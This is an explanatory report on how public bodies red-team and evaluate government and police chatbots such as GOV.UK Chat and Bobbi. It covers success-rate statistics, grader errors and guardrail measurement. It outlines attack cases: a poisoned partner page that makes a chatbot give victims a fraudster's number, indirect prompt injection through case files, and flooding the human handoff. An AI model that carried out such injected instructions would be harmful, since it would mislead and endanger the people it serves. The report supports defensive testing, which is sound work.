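measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of good replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In Gao's test, 45% of the replies were harmful, and the figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Suppose the classifier made errors at the same rate on Marlshire's 200 conversations, of which 6 are real failures. It would catch nearly all 6 and wrongly flag about 31 of the other 194. The measured failure rate would be around 18%, while the true rate is 3%.

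Grading errors can also distort comparisons between tools. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from both. But it makes different kinds of error on each, so one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. The gap can be larger in practice. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-message attacks, reports success rates that differ by about 30% for the same two chat models, depending on which of two graders scored them.

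Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human verdicts on replies to attacks and tested four automated safety graders against them. On a balanced sample, the graders did little better than chance. Another grader had already flagged every reply in that sample as harmful, which made it unusually hard and means it can't show how many failures graders miss overall. The graders also sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. This may be the more useful result for a police team, because it means that adding a second automated grader can't replace human checking.

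Other results are more encouraging. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, a model marked answers against the official answer and agreed with human markers 88% of the time. It wrongly passed under 1% of all the answers, and most of its errors came from marking too strictly. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found that a model with a marking scheme did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Both studies tested how well a model marks the quality of answers, and neither involved attacks on the system. They suggest that Marlshire could trust a model more to identify wrong advice, where it can compare the reply with an approved page, than to make vaguer judgements of harm.

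Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* to test for known faults in model graders, which include sensitivity to the wording of instructions and a bias toward long answers and their own output. Because graders can favour their own output, it seems wise to grade with a model from a different family than the one inside the tool.

People can read all two hundred conversations in about ten hours of work, assuming three minutes each. Marlshire needs an automated grader only for the thousands of variations that its software produces. For those, people should read every reply the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes, without seeing its verdict. Two people should read some of the same replies, because people make mistakes too. Gao's two readers disagreed on 5 of 80 replies, and in two of those a polite opening had misled one reader.

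### From a rate to a risk

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced the failure defined in advance. In Marlshire's test, 6 of 200 attempts succeeded, a rate of 3%. An attacker can try again, so the chance of at least one success can be higher than 3%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

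1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of Marlshire's attempts had the same 3% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 50 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%.

Any published attack success rate needs the number of attempts per prompt beside it. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method was tried 392 times on each prompt and the second only once. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

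The formula also magnifies a grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good replies, then 50 attempts on a perfectly safe tool will produce at least one false success about 39% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to collect several flagged replies for each kind of failure instead of stopping at the first.

A result of zero needs interpretation as well. Suppose n independent attempts all fail. The largest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with this is the one for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

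(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 attempts with no successes, the bound is 1.5%, so the team could not rule out an attack that works once in 70 tries. The same calculation applies to checking the grader. If people read 300 replies that the grader passed and find no failures, up to 1% of the passed replies could still be failures, or 50 out of 5,000.

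Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same probability of success and that no attempt affects another. Testers can get close to this by using a fresh session for each attempt, with no stored memory and a locked version of the software. They should also check that the software isn't reusing saved replies, since repeated copies of one reply count as only one attempt. Real attackers often don't meet these assumptions. Someone who revises an attack after reading each reply will usually do better than the formulas predict. If the force suspends an attacker's account after three suspicious messages, the attacker will do worse than predicted.

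### Why Marlshire's average misleads

The six successes are not spread across the 40 scenarios. They lie in two of them, with three successes in five attempts each, and the other 38 had none. If the two weak scenarios really succeed 60% of the time and the rest never do, the same 3% average leads to very different risks:

| What the attacker does | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Picks a scenario at random for each of 50 attempts | 78% |
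| Picks one scenario at random and repeats it 50 times | 5% |
| Knows one of the weak scenarios and tries it twice | 84% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.4^2. It is the most relevant one for a public chatbot because an attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it and tell other people, while the average describes only an attacker who does not reuse what worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in real models. When they made the replies more random, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% across most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries went up. This happened because many prompts that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working.

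Five attempts per scenario are also very few. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the team picked these two scenarios because they failed, so 60% is more likely to be too high than too low. For each of the 38 clean scenarios, the exact upper bound on the rate after five attempts is 45% (3/n is too rough for so few attempts). Marlshire should run the two weak scenarios another 50 times and add attempts to any clean scenario whose failure would be serious.

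The 200 attempts came from running 40 scenarios five times each, and repeated runs of one scenario mostly show how that scenario behaves. They therefore provide less evidence about the tool than 200 different scenarios would. If all 200 attempts had been clean, the upper bound on the share of weak scenarios would have been closer to 3/40, or 7.5%, than to 3/200, or 1.5%. Even the 7.5% figure assumes that the 40 scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, but the team picked them by hand.

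### Severity beside the rate

Marlshire's two weak scenarios have the same rate, 60%. In one, a persistent user pushes the chatbot into misstating the deadline for a complaint, and that user is the person most likely to read the wrong date. In the other, text on the charity's page puts a fraudster's phone number into replies about support for victims. The attacker has to alter the page only once, and after that 60% of people who ask an ordinary question receive the number.

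A low rate can be serious too. Suppose the chatbot failed to mention 999 in one of every 200 conversations where someone described immediate danger. If 1,000 people a year wrote to it in that situation, about five would not be told about 999. Refusing one harmless question in ten would look 20 times worse on a chart of rates.

Multiplying severity by rate to get a single score would hide these differences again. It is better to report the two side by side, along with who is harmed and what access the attacker needs. Marlshire's entry for the second scenario reads: high severity; victims of crime could contact a fraudster; the attacker must be able to edit a partner's page; 3 successes in 5 attempts, 50 more to follow.

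## Tests run by the public body before and during launch

Marlshire's results are invented, but some real results are available for GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and has since written about most stages of testing, including some of the attacks. The two police forces behind Bobbi have told the public much less about how they tested it.

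### From prototype to pilot

The first version of GOV.UK Chat used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write its answers. The team tested it in five phases of a couple of weeks each. The first three stayed inside government, which makes sense because early failures would not reach the public. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that colleagues from across government "tried their hardest to break the system" during these phases. The team then let in a dozen users, followed by 1,000 invited users.

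Matthew Gregory, the project's lead data scientist, wrote in reply to a reader's comment that the model had been "quite robust" against people who tried to break it, and that the team had built safeguards against the exploits it observed. He didn't say how many people took part or how often they succeeded.

The team saw the tool invent a few answers for ordinary users who weren't trying to make it fail, mostly when their questions were ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. People will probably act on a false answer more readily if it comes from the government than if it comes from a commercial chatbot, so it can do more damage.

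By July 2024 the developers sounded less confident. In a design note, *Output guardrails* (2024), they wrote that red teaming had exposed problems they didn't believe they could solve by rewording the model's instructions. They decided to check each answer after the model had written it.

The developers could have given every rule its own call to a language model, which would have made failures easier to trace but the tool slower and more expensive. Training a special model might have been more accurate, but it needed a large set of examples. They chose a single call to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to compare the finished answer with all the rules at once, because this had done well in their tests and they had a deadline. They knew that such a complicated set of instructions might fail.

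They were most worried about blocking good answers, and wrote that letting some inappropriate answers through was acceptable in a closed pilot. The project's documentation from April 2026 still describes a single call that returns the numbers of any broken rules, so the public release seems to use the same design. But the pilot is no longer closed, so that reason for accepting missed failures no longer applies.

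In November 2024, just before the larger web pilot, the Government Digital Service acknowledged that it had run into jailbreaks during internal testing and had strengthened the guardrails in response. It was also working with two other government teams: the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the public sector, and the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

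These specialists attacked the system, and their findings helped shape the checks on questions and answers. Content designers and legal advisers also contributed. The Government Digital Service made it a principle that improvements must work across the whole of GOV.UK, with no special fixes for particular questions. This principle is also good for security, because a filter that blocks the exact wording of one attack will usually miss a reworded version.

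The IT Health Check followed in September 2025. Its testers and those at AISI judged the chatbot resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. The Government Digital Service included the warning in its transparency record but no attack counts or success rates, so readers can't tell how resilient the chatbot was.

AISI's caution is consistent with its other results. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that AISI found every advanced AI system it tested open to some form of bypass. GOV.UK Chat runs on a commercial model of this kind. An attacker would also have to get past its extra checks, but most of these are language models too and may have the same weakness.

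### Two pilots and 508 attacks

The team then tested the chatbot with the public, first on the web and later in the GOV.UK app. The figures come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers that the team reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Assessors passed an answer only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question. Even so, an honest user is far more likely to get an incomplete or wrong answer than to be harmed by someone else's jailbreak.

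The team counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot across both pilots, about one in every 52 questions, and says the guardrails blocked them all. By the 3/n rule, that result puts the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.6%.

Even at a rate of 0.6%, someone who tried 100 times would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also depends on assumptions that the pilots did not meet.

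People who try to jailbreak a chatbot tend to repeat the same trick. If 100 users had each sent five versions of one trick, the pilots would be closer to 100 independent tests than to 508, and the bound would be about 3%. The team hasn't said how many users made the attempts.

Most of these users had come to ask about things like tax, benefits and visas, and had little to gain from a successful attack. A user who casually tries a well-known trick provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could do after spending a week looking for a new one.

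The system also changed. Under the July 2024 plan for the pilot, GPT-4o would check answers, but by October 2025 the Government Digital Service was using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Between the pilots, the team also changed the chatbot so that it asked for clarification of ambiguous questions. The total of 508 includes attacks on both the older and newer versions. If attacks made up the same share of questions in both pilots, only about 51 of them targeted the version in the app, which was closer to the public release. Those 51 blocked attempts alone give a bound of about 6%.

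A bigger worry is that the team doesn't explain how it identified the 508 attempts. If it counted the questions that the jailbreak check flagged, a perfect record would be almost automatic, because the system blocks questions by flagging them. Any attack that the check missed would be counted as an ordinary question.

The team may have used a better method, and staff did read some of the conversations. In the web pilot, they scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, or less than 5% of the total. If those pairs were a random sample and contained no successful jailbreaks, then by the same 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of all the pilot's answers, or about 66, could still have been successful jailbreaks. Monitoring software can direct staff to suspicious conversations, but only those it detects.

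So "all blocked" is best read as meaning that every attack the team noticed was blocked. That is consistent with the transparency record's warning that a future attack might succeed, and the warning is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to copy the design.

### Measuring the guardrail itself

A count of blocked attacks only partly measures how well a guardrail works. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, advises developers to treat a guardrail as a classifier that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, and to evaluate it like any other classifier. The GOV.UK Chat figures lack two of the measures GovTech recommends, recall (the share of attacks that the guardrail catches) and precision (the share of blocked messages that were attacks).

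Suppose a chatbot receives 15,000 questions, of which 300 are attacks. A guardrail with 95% recall blocks 285 attacks and misses 15. If it also blocks 1% of the 14,700 legitimate questions, that adds another 147. Precision is 285 out of 432, or 66%, so about a third of the blocked questions were legitimate. A team that looked only at the 432 blocked questions might mistake them all for attacks, and it would not see the 15 attacks that got through.

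The Government Digital Service has used precision and recall to develop the parts of its chatbot that classify text, so it may already have these figures for the jailbreak check. They would be more informative than the 508 if the team also described the attacks in its test set, because a guardrail can have perfect recall on two-year-old attacks and still miss newer ones.

Singapore has gone further than Britain in one respect, by offering its public bodies guardrails as a shared service called Sentinel. According to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*, Sentinel checks inputs and outputs for problems including prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and toxic language. This is the agency's description of its own product, and it does not include any measure of how well Sentinel works.

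Sharing a guardrail can help a small agency that couldn't build or test one alone. But an attack that gets past Sentinel in one agency's tool may well work in another's, so one weakness could affect tools across government. Public bodies also receive very different messages, and a filter that works well on questions about parking permits might block a victim who quotes the threats she has received. Each agency would still have to test the shared guardrail on its own users' messages and measure over-refusal.

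### A quiet launch, and what comes next

The GOV.UK Chat team switched the tool on for app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, watched how people used it, and announced it on 14 May. In the weeks after the March release, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). AISI and other security experts had tested the system again before that release. The team reports the same performance as in the recent pilot but gives no new count of jailbreak attempts. At the pilots' rate, there would have been nearly 300.

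A quiet launch is a useful test because the users are real, the settings are final, and most people who might attack the tool for fun haven't heard of it yet. For that last reason, though, good results from an unadvertised service are poor evidence of what will happen after the announcement. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the official launch. They have to opt in to the chatbot, but that is still nearly 900 times as many potential users as the app pilot had.

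Some users will also paste in personal details they shouldn't. One reader commented publicly on the launch announcement to ask for help with a visa account, leaving spaces where a passport number and an application number had evidently been. The team's published examples of what its pattern search catches include neither kind of number. A tester could easily try both, in the various ways people type them.

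In August 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the chatbot as experimental. New users see three opening screens, one of which reminds them that AI makes mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. Users had told the designers that the chatbot felt more capable than they expected from the government, and the designers were trying not to oversell it.

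The Government Digital Service plans to introduce "agentic loops" in March 2027, which will let the model take several steps, such as repeated searches, before it answers. It also plans to stream answers so that users can start reading before the model has finished writing. Answers currently take 10.7 seconds on average, and pilot users wanted them sooner.

Streaming undermines the guardrail that came out of the 2024 red teaming, which compares a complete answer with the rules before the user sees any of it. With streaming, the software would have to check the answer in pieces, and a piece can look harmless until the next one arrives. It could instead withdraw a bad answer after the user has read half of it. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that streaming means redesigning some of its safety checks. The 508 blocked attempts will then be weak evidence of how well the new system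 works, and the team will need to rerun its old attacks and invent new ones that exploit the piece-by-piece checking.

### Bobbi's 200 testers

Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched the chatbot Bobbi in November 2025. More than 200 people tried it during development, according to the account the forces gave at launch, reported in Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). The testers included representatives of victim-care groups and members of independent scrutiny panels, which review police work on the public's behalf.

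This sounds like acceptance testing, in which people like the eventual users try a product and report problems. The work is valuable, and security testers are bad at it. A victim-care worker may notice that an accurate answer would frighten someone who has just left a violent partner, or that a vague question is really a request for help. Marlshire put a call handler and a charity volunteer on its red team for the same reason.

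The forces' statement does not mention an adversarial test, or give the number of conversations, the failures testers found or the standard Bobbi had to meet. Salesforce, the supplier, refers to "rigorous testing and piloting over 12 weeks", which could include red teaming or could mean only that staff asked it many routine questions. The forces may have commissioned a security test and kept it private. Unless they disclose one, the trial with 200 testers is evidence that Bobbi is helpful and polite, but very weak evidence that it can withstand an attack.

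The number of testers is also small compared with how much Bobbi is used. Bobbi handles over 200 non-emergency enquiries a day on its own, according to Salesforce's *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police*. If each tester held three conversations, the forces tested about as many conversations before launch as Bobbi now handles in three days. The 200 testers would probably have missed a failure that occurs once in 2,000 conversations, but at the current rate it would happen about every ten days.

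Chief Superintendent Simon Dodds, who heads contact management for both forces, said that Bobbi would "always remain as a work in progress" as staff fix bugs and keep up with changes in the law. That is honest, and better than treating the launch as the end of the work, but it also means that the tool has changed somewhat since the 200 people tested it. Each change needs a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether old failures have returned.

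The forces did foresee one kind of abuse, warning that misuse would draw staff away from real incidents. Bobbi passes a chat to a human operator when it cannot answer or when the user asks for a person, so an attacker can do harm even if Bobbi refuses every improper request. To test this, a red team could send a burst of nonsense conversations to a copy of the system and measure how much longer a genuine user has to wait. A test that checked only Bobbi's replies would count all of those conversations as successes.

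The information Bobbi can read matters even more. At launch, it worked only from material the two forces supplied, which City AM's *AI to answer your 101 calls, leaving 999 calls to humans* describes as around 90 internal articles. An attacker who extracted all of them would have learned roughly what a call handler tells the public anyway.

Nearly half of the two forces' non-emergency calls, about 400,000 a year, came from people who wanted to know what was happening with their case, according to Salesforce. That gives the forces a strong reason to connect Bobbi to case records, but their launch statement describes no such access. It remains unclear whether they have connected it, and the whole threat model depends on this.

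If Bobbi had access to cases, it would have to verify who is asking. An abusive former partner may know a victim's date of birth, address and perhaps crime number, which a simple identity check would ask for. Bobbi would also read text written by outsiders, such as a suspect's messages copied into an officer's notes, which would make indirect prompt injection possible. GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check would offer little protection here, because it examines the user's question and the hostile text would be in the case file. If Bobbi had no case access during the original testing, that testing covered none of these risks, and the forces would need to test again before connecting Bobbi to case records.

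Essex Police's privacy notice describes the force's version of Bobbi as a service for "non-emergency, low-risk enquiries". Essex can learn from the earlier trial, but its articles, its operators and the route between them may differ, so it would still need to run its own tests even if Thames Valley produced a thorough red-team report.

### Testing from the inside

A public body that tests its own tool can see details of how it works that outsiders cannot. The Government Digital Service keeps the wording of its guardrail rules in a private repository and stores the details of each model's response. If an attack gets past the check on questions but the main model refuses to answer, an outsider sees only the refusal, while the team can see that the check failed and repair it before somebody finds a way past both layers.

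Insiders can also test the finished system with its real documents, and repeat the test whenever a model or a rule changes. For most public bodies, this will be the only testing frequent enough to keep up with changes to the product.

Independent testing is harder to arrange from inside government. AISI has expertise that a chatbot team lacks, but it advised on the guardrails as well as attacking them, and it belongs to the same department as the Government Digital Service. Neither fact shows that AISI tested the chatbot leniently, and its warning about jailbreaks suggests that it didn't. But the body that wanted to launch the chatbot also decided which results to publish. Readers have the reassuring count of 508 but only a one-line summary of the expert attacks, though a fuller account of those attacks would have been much better evidence.

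Even a team with full access cannot find every attack that the monitoring missed, but it can estimate the number by planting its own attacks among ordinary conversations and counting how many the monitoring detects. If the monitoring detected 45 of 50 planted attacks, a count of 508 detected real attacks would imply about 56 more that went unrecorded. The estimate would hold only for attacks that resemble the planted ones, and the people who built the checks often choose which attacks to plant.

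## Exercises with outside testers

In November 2025, people from policing, government, industry and universities spent a day and a half trying out language models on police tasks and discussing how forces should evaluate them. The Home Office, the National Police Chiefs' Council and PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, ran the workshop. They supplied a system for each of four tasks, which PROBabLE Futures describes in a policy brief:

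- An officer finds a foreign-language recording on a suspect's phone and uploads it to get a translated transcript.
- An officer interviews a vulnerable victim in English, and software transcribes the recording for the case file.
- An officer films a public order incident on a body-worn camera and asks for a short written summary.
- An officer takes over a colleague's investigation and asks a chatbot what is in the case files.

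The evaluation was a hackathon, a short event where people work with software together. Outsiders used the tools and looked for ways they could go wrong, which is close to red teaming, but the event was not mainly a security test. The published findings include no attempt to plant an instruction in a recording or a case file, although a suspect could do either.

The organisers have not published the number of participants, the names of the systems or a count of errors, so the workshop is better evidence of what informed people worry about than of how often the tools fail.

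### What the workshop concluded

Like the College of Policing, participants wanted forces to test with data from real police systems. One participant listed things that make an interview hard to transcribe, including regional accents, whispering, shouting, background noise and several people talking at once. But a distressed victim may be unable to give meaningful consent to the use of a recording of their interview. PROBabLE Futures suggests that independent testers could design the tests while the force supplies the sensitive data.

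The group also recommends that live testing begin with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, and move on to sexual offences later. This order is sensible for catching ordinary errors but works less well for attacks. Few people have much reason to tamper with a shoplifting file, so a force would learn little about the risk in a murder case from trouble-free tests on shoplifting cases.

On metrics, participants distrusted any single score. The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which compares the transcript with a correct version:

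word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct version

PROBabLE Futures recommends weighting errors by the harm they could do, and comparing the tool with a person doing the same job. For example, transcription software that drops 100 "ums" from a victim's 2,000-word interview has an error rate of 5%. Software that drops only the "not" from "I did not agree" has an error rate of 0.05%, but that error could wreck the case.

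None of the brief's 20 recommendations is for forces to test systems with hostile material, such as a message a suspect records to mislead the software. The closest to red teaming is that evaluators should stress-test systems on edge cases, but an edge case need only be unusual, such as a frightened witness whispering.

Participants were most sceptical about human review. They worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. One asked which human would do the checking, and when, adding that it "can't just be any human". Others thought experienced officers would know what to ask a chatbot and notice when it missed something, so PROBabLE Futures recommends giving these officers access first.

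Layout also seemed to matter. For video summaries, participants strongly preferred timestamped bullet points to a polished narrative. An officer can check each point against the recording and is less likely to read a story into a list. PROBabLE Futures wants suppliers to design tools that deliberately slow users down in this way.

It also warns against treating saved time as proof that a tool works, since officers may be faster because they have stopped checking. This could be awkward for PoliceAI. In the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the policing minister said the national centre would free up the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers. If a pilot has to show saved hours, an officer who takes the time to read every source document will look like a problem.

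The workshop didn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. A red team could measure this by planting known errors in summaries and counting how many the officers correct.

Nine of the 20 recommendations are addressed to PoliceAI, which has little time to act on them. The Home Office plans to trial tools that help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence. The trials are planned for up to ten forces during 2026–27, and the Home Office wants every force to have the tools in 2027. Much of the evidence will come from seized devices, so suspects will have written some of it.

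No police force or justice body appears to have published a red-team exercise with outside testers in 2026. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate models on police action scenarios, but without an attacker. The larger public exercises come from other parts of government.

### Two hundred clinicians and 800 findings

The US Department of Defense has tested models on two tasks that resemble police work, summarising clinical notes about a person and answering questions through a medical advice chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran the exercise. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces the January 2025 release in which the department announced the results.

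More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system tested three well-known models. They used realistic cases they had invented, so no patient's data was at risk. The participants produced over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

The department has not explained what counted as a finding. The word "potential" leaves open whether anyone reproduced the failures, and the release gives neither their severity nor the number of conversations. The 800 findings average about four for each of the 200 testers. If each tester held ten conversations, that would be an alarming rate of one finding for every two or three conversations, but if each held 100, it would be one in 25. It is also unclear how many separate weaknesses the testers found, since many of them may have reported the same one.

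A spokesperson told DefenseScoop for *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) that the findings included demographic bias, but shared little else. The department also masked the names of the three models. Masking is good practice during a test, because a tester who expects one company's model to be better may grade it more generously. Keeping the names secret afterwards, however, prevents a hospital from knowing whether it already uses the worst of the three.

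The spokesperson said the team had designed the exercise to minimise selection bias. But the participants were volunteers who had expressed interest, and people who are curious about AI may use it differently from colleagues who would rather avoid it.

The department plans to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and it is writing a playbook so that other parts of the military can run similar exercises. In its defence, estimating a failure rate was not its main aim. Matthew Johnson, who led the work, valued it partly for "generating a mass of testing data". For a benchmark, varied and realistic examples matter more than the total number of attempts. Someone does need to remove the duplicates, though, or a product could score well by fixing the one weakness that everybody reported.

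### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has published much more about how it tested and counted. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing: fixed questions to check what an application can do, red teaming to stress it, and field tests to see how people normally use it.

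Any adult living in the United States could join the red team online in the autumn of 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Some of the paper's writers work for Humane Intelligence, which organised this exercise too, so they have an interest in its success.

NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for more serious risks. Testers tried to make a television guide reveal the ending of a series, a meal planner suggest food that the user couldn't eat, and a travel planner invent places or routes. The spoilers represented private or dangerous information, the meals risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and the travel plans confident falsehoods.

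By using stand-ins such as TV spoilers, NIST could open the test to outside testers without showing them anything sensitive. But a developer may have trained a model extensively to protect home addresses and not at all to withhold spoilers, so a result about spoilers may not carry over to a police tool.

NIST's definition of failure does apply to police and government tools. An application violated its guardrail if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so over-refusal counted as a failure. The questionnaire also asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, which allows a success rate to be calculated, although it relies on each tester's own count and judgment.

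Independent grading was difficult even for these simple tasks. Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. Asked whether an application had violated its guardrail, for example by spoiling a television series, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and they couldn't tell in the other 111 cases (15%).

NIST (2025) also reports a smaller set of calibrated verdicts. Calibration usually means that graders agree on how to apply a rule. In this set, 49 of 267 verdicts (18%) were violations, compared with 29% of the definite verdicts in the uncalibrated set. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not account for the whole drop. Neither figure is a success rate for the red team, because the annotators also labelled conversations from the other levels of testing.

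NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published one example for each task:

| Level of testing | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, which represent different applications and tasks. Comparing results within each column is more useful. The travel planner looked almost free of risk on fixed questions and considerably worse once people attacked it, while the meal planner did worst on the fixed questions. The scores can't establish which kind of test is best, because they don't draw on the same questions at every level. But a buyer would get a very different impression from the first row alone than from the second alone.

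### The report that stayed unpublished

The organisers held a second exercise in October 2024 at a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues explain that they recruited testers from the top 30 scorers in the first exercise and divided them into two teams. The teams tested office software built on generative AI from four companies or other model owners. One tool used RAG to answer questions from documents.

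This exercise is more relevant to police tools than the recipes are, since a case-file chatbot is also software that answers from documents. It is also the one with the least official information. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 testers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards.

One of the testers confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities that was never published. The tester notes that this was in January 2025, when the US government changed hands, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. The Decoder also reports that the reasons were political. Kennedy and colleagues don't give a reason, and refer to the government body only as an "undisclosed" partner. Wired ran a story about the work in August 2025.

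The public can see how NIST tests but not what the Arlington testers found. NIST has released the pilot's instructions, questionnaires, annotation counts and example scores, and its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page lists the design documents and the code for the test interface. A government has good reason to withhold working attacks on products that people still use, but it could have published the number of failures of each type without helping an attacker much. Police forces that hire outside testers could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing beforehand what the testers may publish and when.

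### Whether it matters who does the testing

Kennedy and colleagues argue that a developer's own red team is often too uniform, knows too much about the test, and favours the developer's list of harms over harms that users would name. Most organisers of outside exercises hold some version of this view and expect domain experts, security specialists and affected people to find different problems.

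Domain experts should be good at noticing content that is plausible but wrong. A prosecutor would probably notice if a summary said a witness saw something she had only heard about from a neighbour, but a software engineer might not. The military clinicians' findings fit this, but only clinicians and healthcare analysts took part, so nobody knows how many of the 800 findings other people would have missed.

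Security specialists should be better at finding ways to reach restricted data, such as through a search index that ignores access rights. The Arlington exercise is weak evidence of this, because its testers qualified by doing well in the online round and came from many disciplines. If anything, it suggests that some people outside security are also good at attacking these systems.

Affected people may recognise harms that neither of the other groups thought to list. Suppose a police chatbot offers to confirm a report by text message. A survivor of domestic abuse might see at once that her partner could read the message. PROBabLE Futures recommends involving affected people, along with prosecutors, defence lawyers and independent experts. It suggests looking beyond the police partly because workshop participants worried that staff might sabotage a test to protect their jobs. A manager who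 has already bought the tool might instead be tempted to help it pass.

The case for outside testers is strongest for language and culture. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence held a challenge on bias that covered nine countries and languages. The University of Tokyo's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024) explains that harmful content differs between cultures, while most red teaming has a Western focus. A tester who doesn't speak Tamil, for example, cannot recognise an insult in Tamil.

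The evidence for the rest is thin. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses the roles of institutions, experts and the public, but it presents an argument, not measurements. None of the exercises described here gave separate groups the same tool for the same length of time and compared the groups' findings.

NIST comes closest, because it scored the red teamers' own impressions separately from the annotators' labels. The annotators' scores were higher for all three applications (3.52 against 2.24 for the travel planner). But the two groups answered different questions, which may explain the gap.

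A proper comparison of different kinds of testers wouldn't be very expensive. A police force could give a locked copy of its chatbot to ten call handlers, ten security testers and ten people from victims' groups for a day each, and have graders assess their reports without knowing who wrote them. Until someone does this, a mixed team is a reasonable choice, because its members at least know different things.

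### Shallow reports and missing denominators

Critics of crowdsourced testing say it produces many shallow or repeated reports from an unknown number of attempts. The Defense Department's 800 findings are open to this criticism. The organisers of a series of public contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference, have shown that these problems can be avoided.

*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, a set of slides on the 2023 contest, records 2,244 users and 17,469 conversations, so the number of failures can be compared with the amount of testing. Users submitted 6,384 claimed failures, and the judges accepted 2,702 of them, or 42% (the slides give 45%). Because the judges rejected more than half of the claims, a count of raw reports can be badly inflated.

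Judging also takes a lot of work. At five minutes each, 6,384 submissions would take over 500 hours. The target in 2024 was a model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024), by the institute's staff and their partners, lists the workload of judging reports as one of their six main difficulties.

The 2024 organisers responded by asking for better reports. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a winner's account of the contest. Judges advised him on how to improve his submission, and he earned his first payment after adding statistics. On the second day, the organisers added a harder tier that required testers to collect hundreds of samples to show that a substantial flaw was not due to chance. Thirty failures in 300 tries, for instance, would put the true failure rate between about 7% and 14%,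 which is more useful than a screenshot of one failure.

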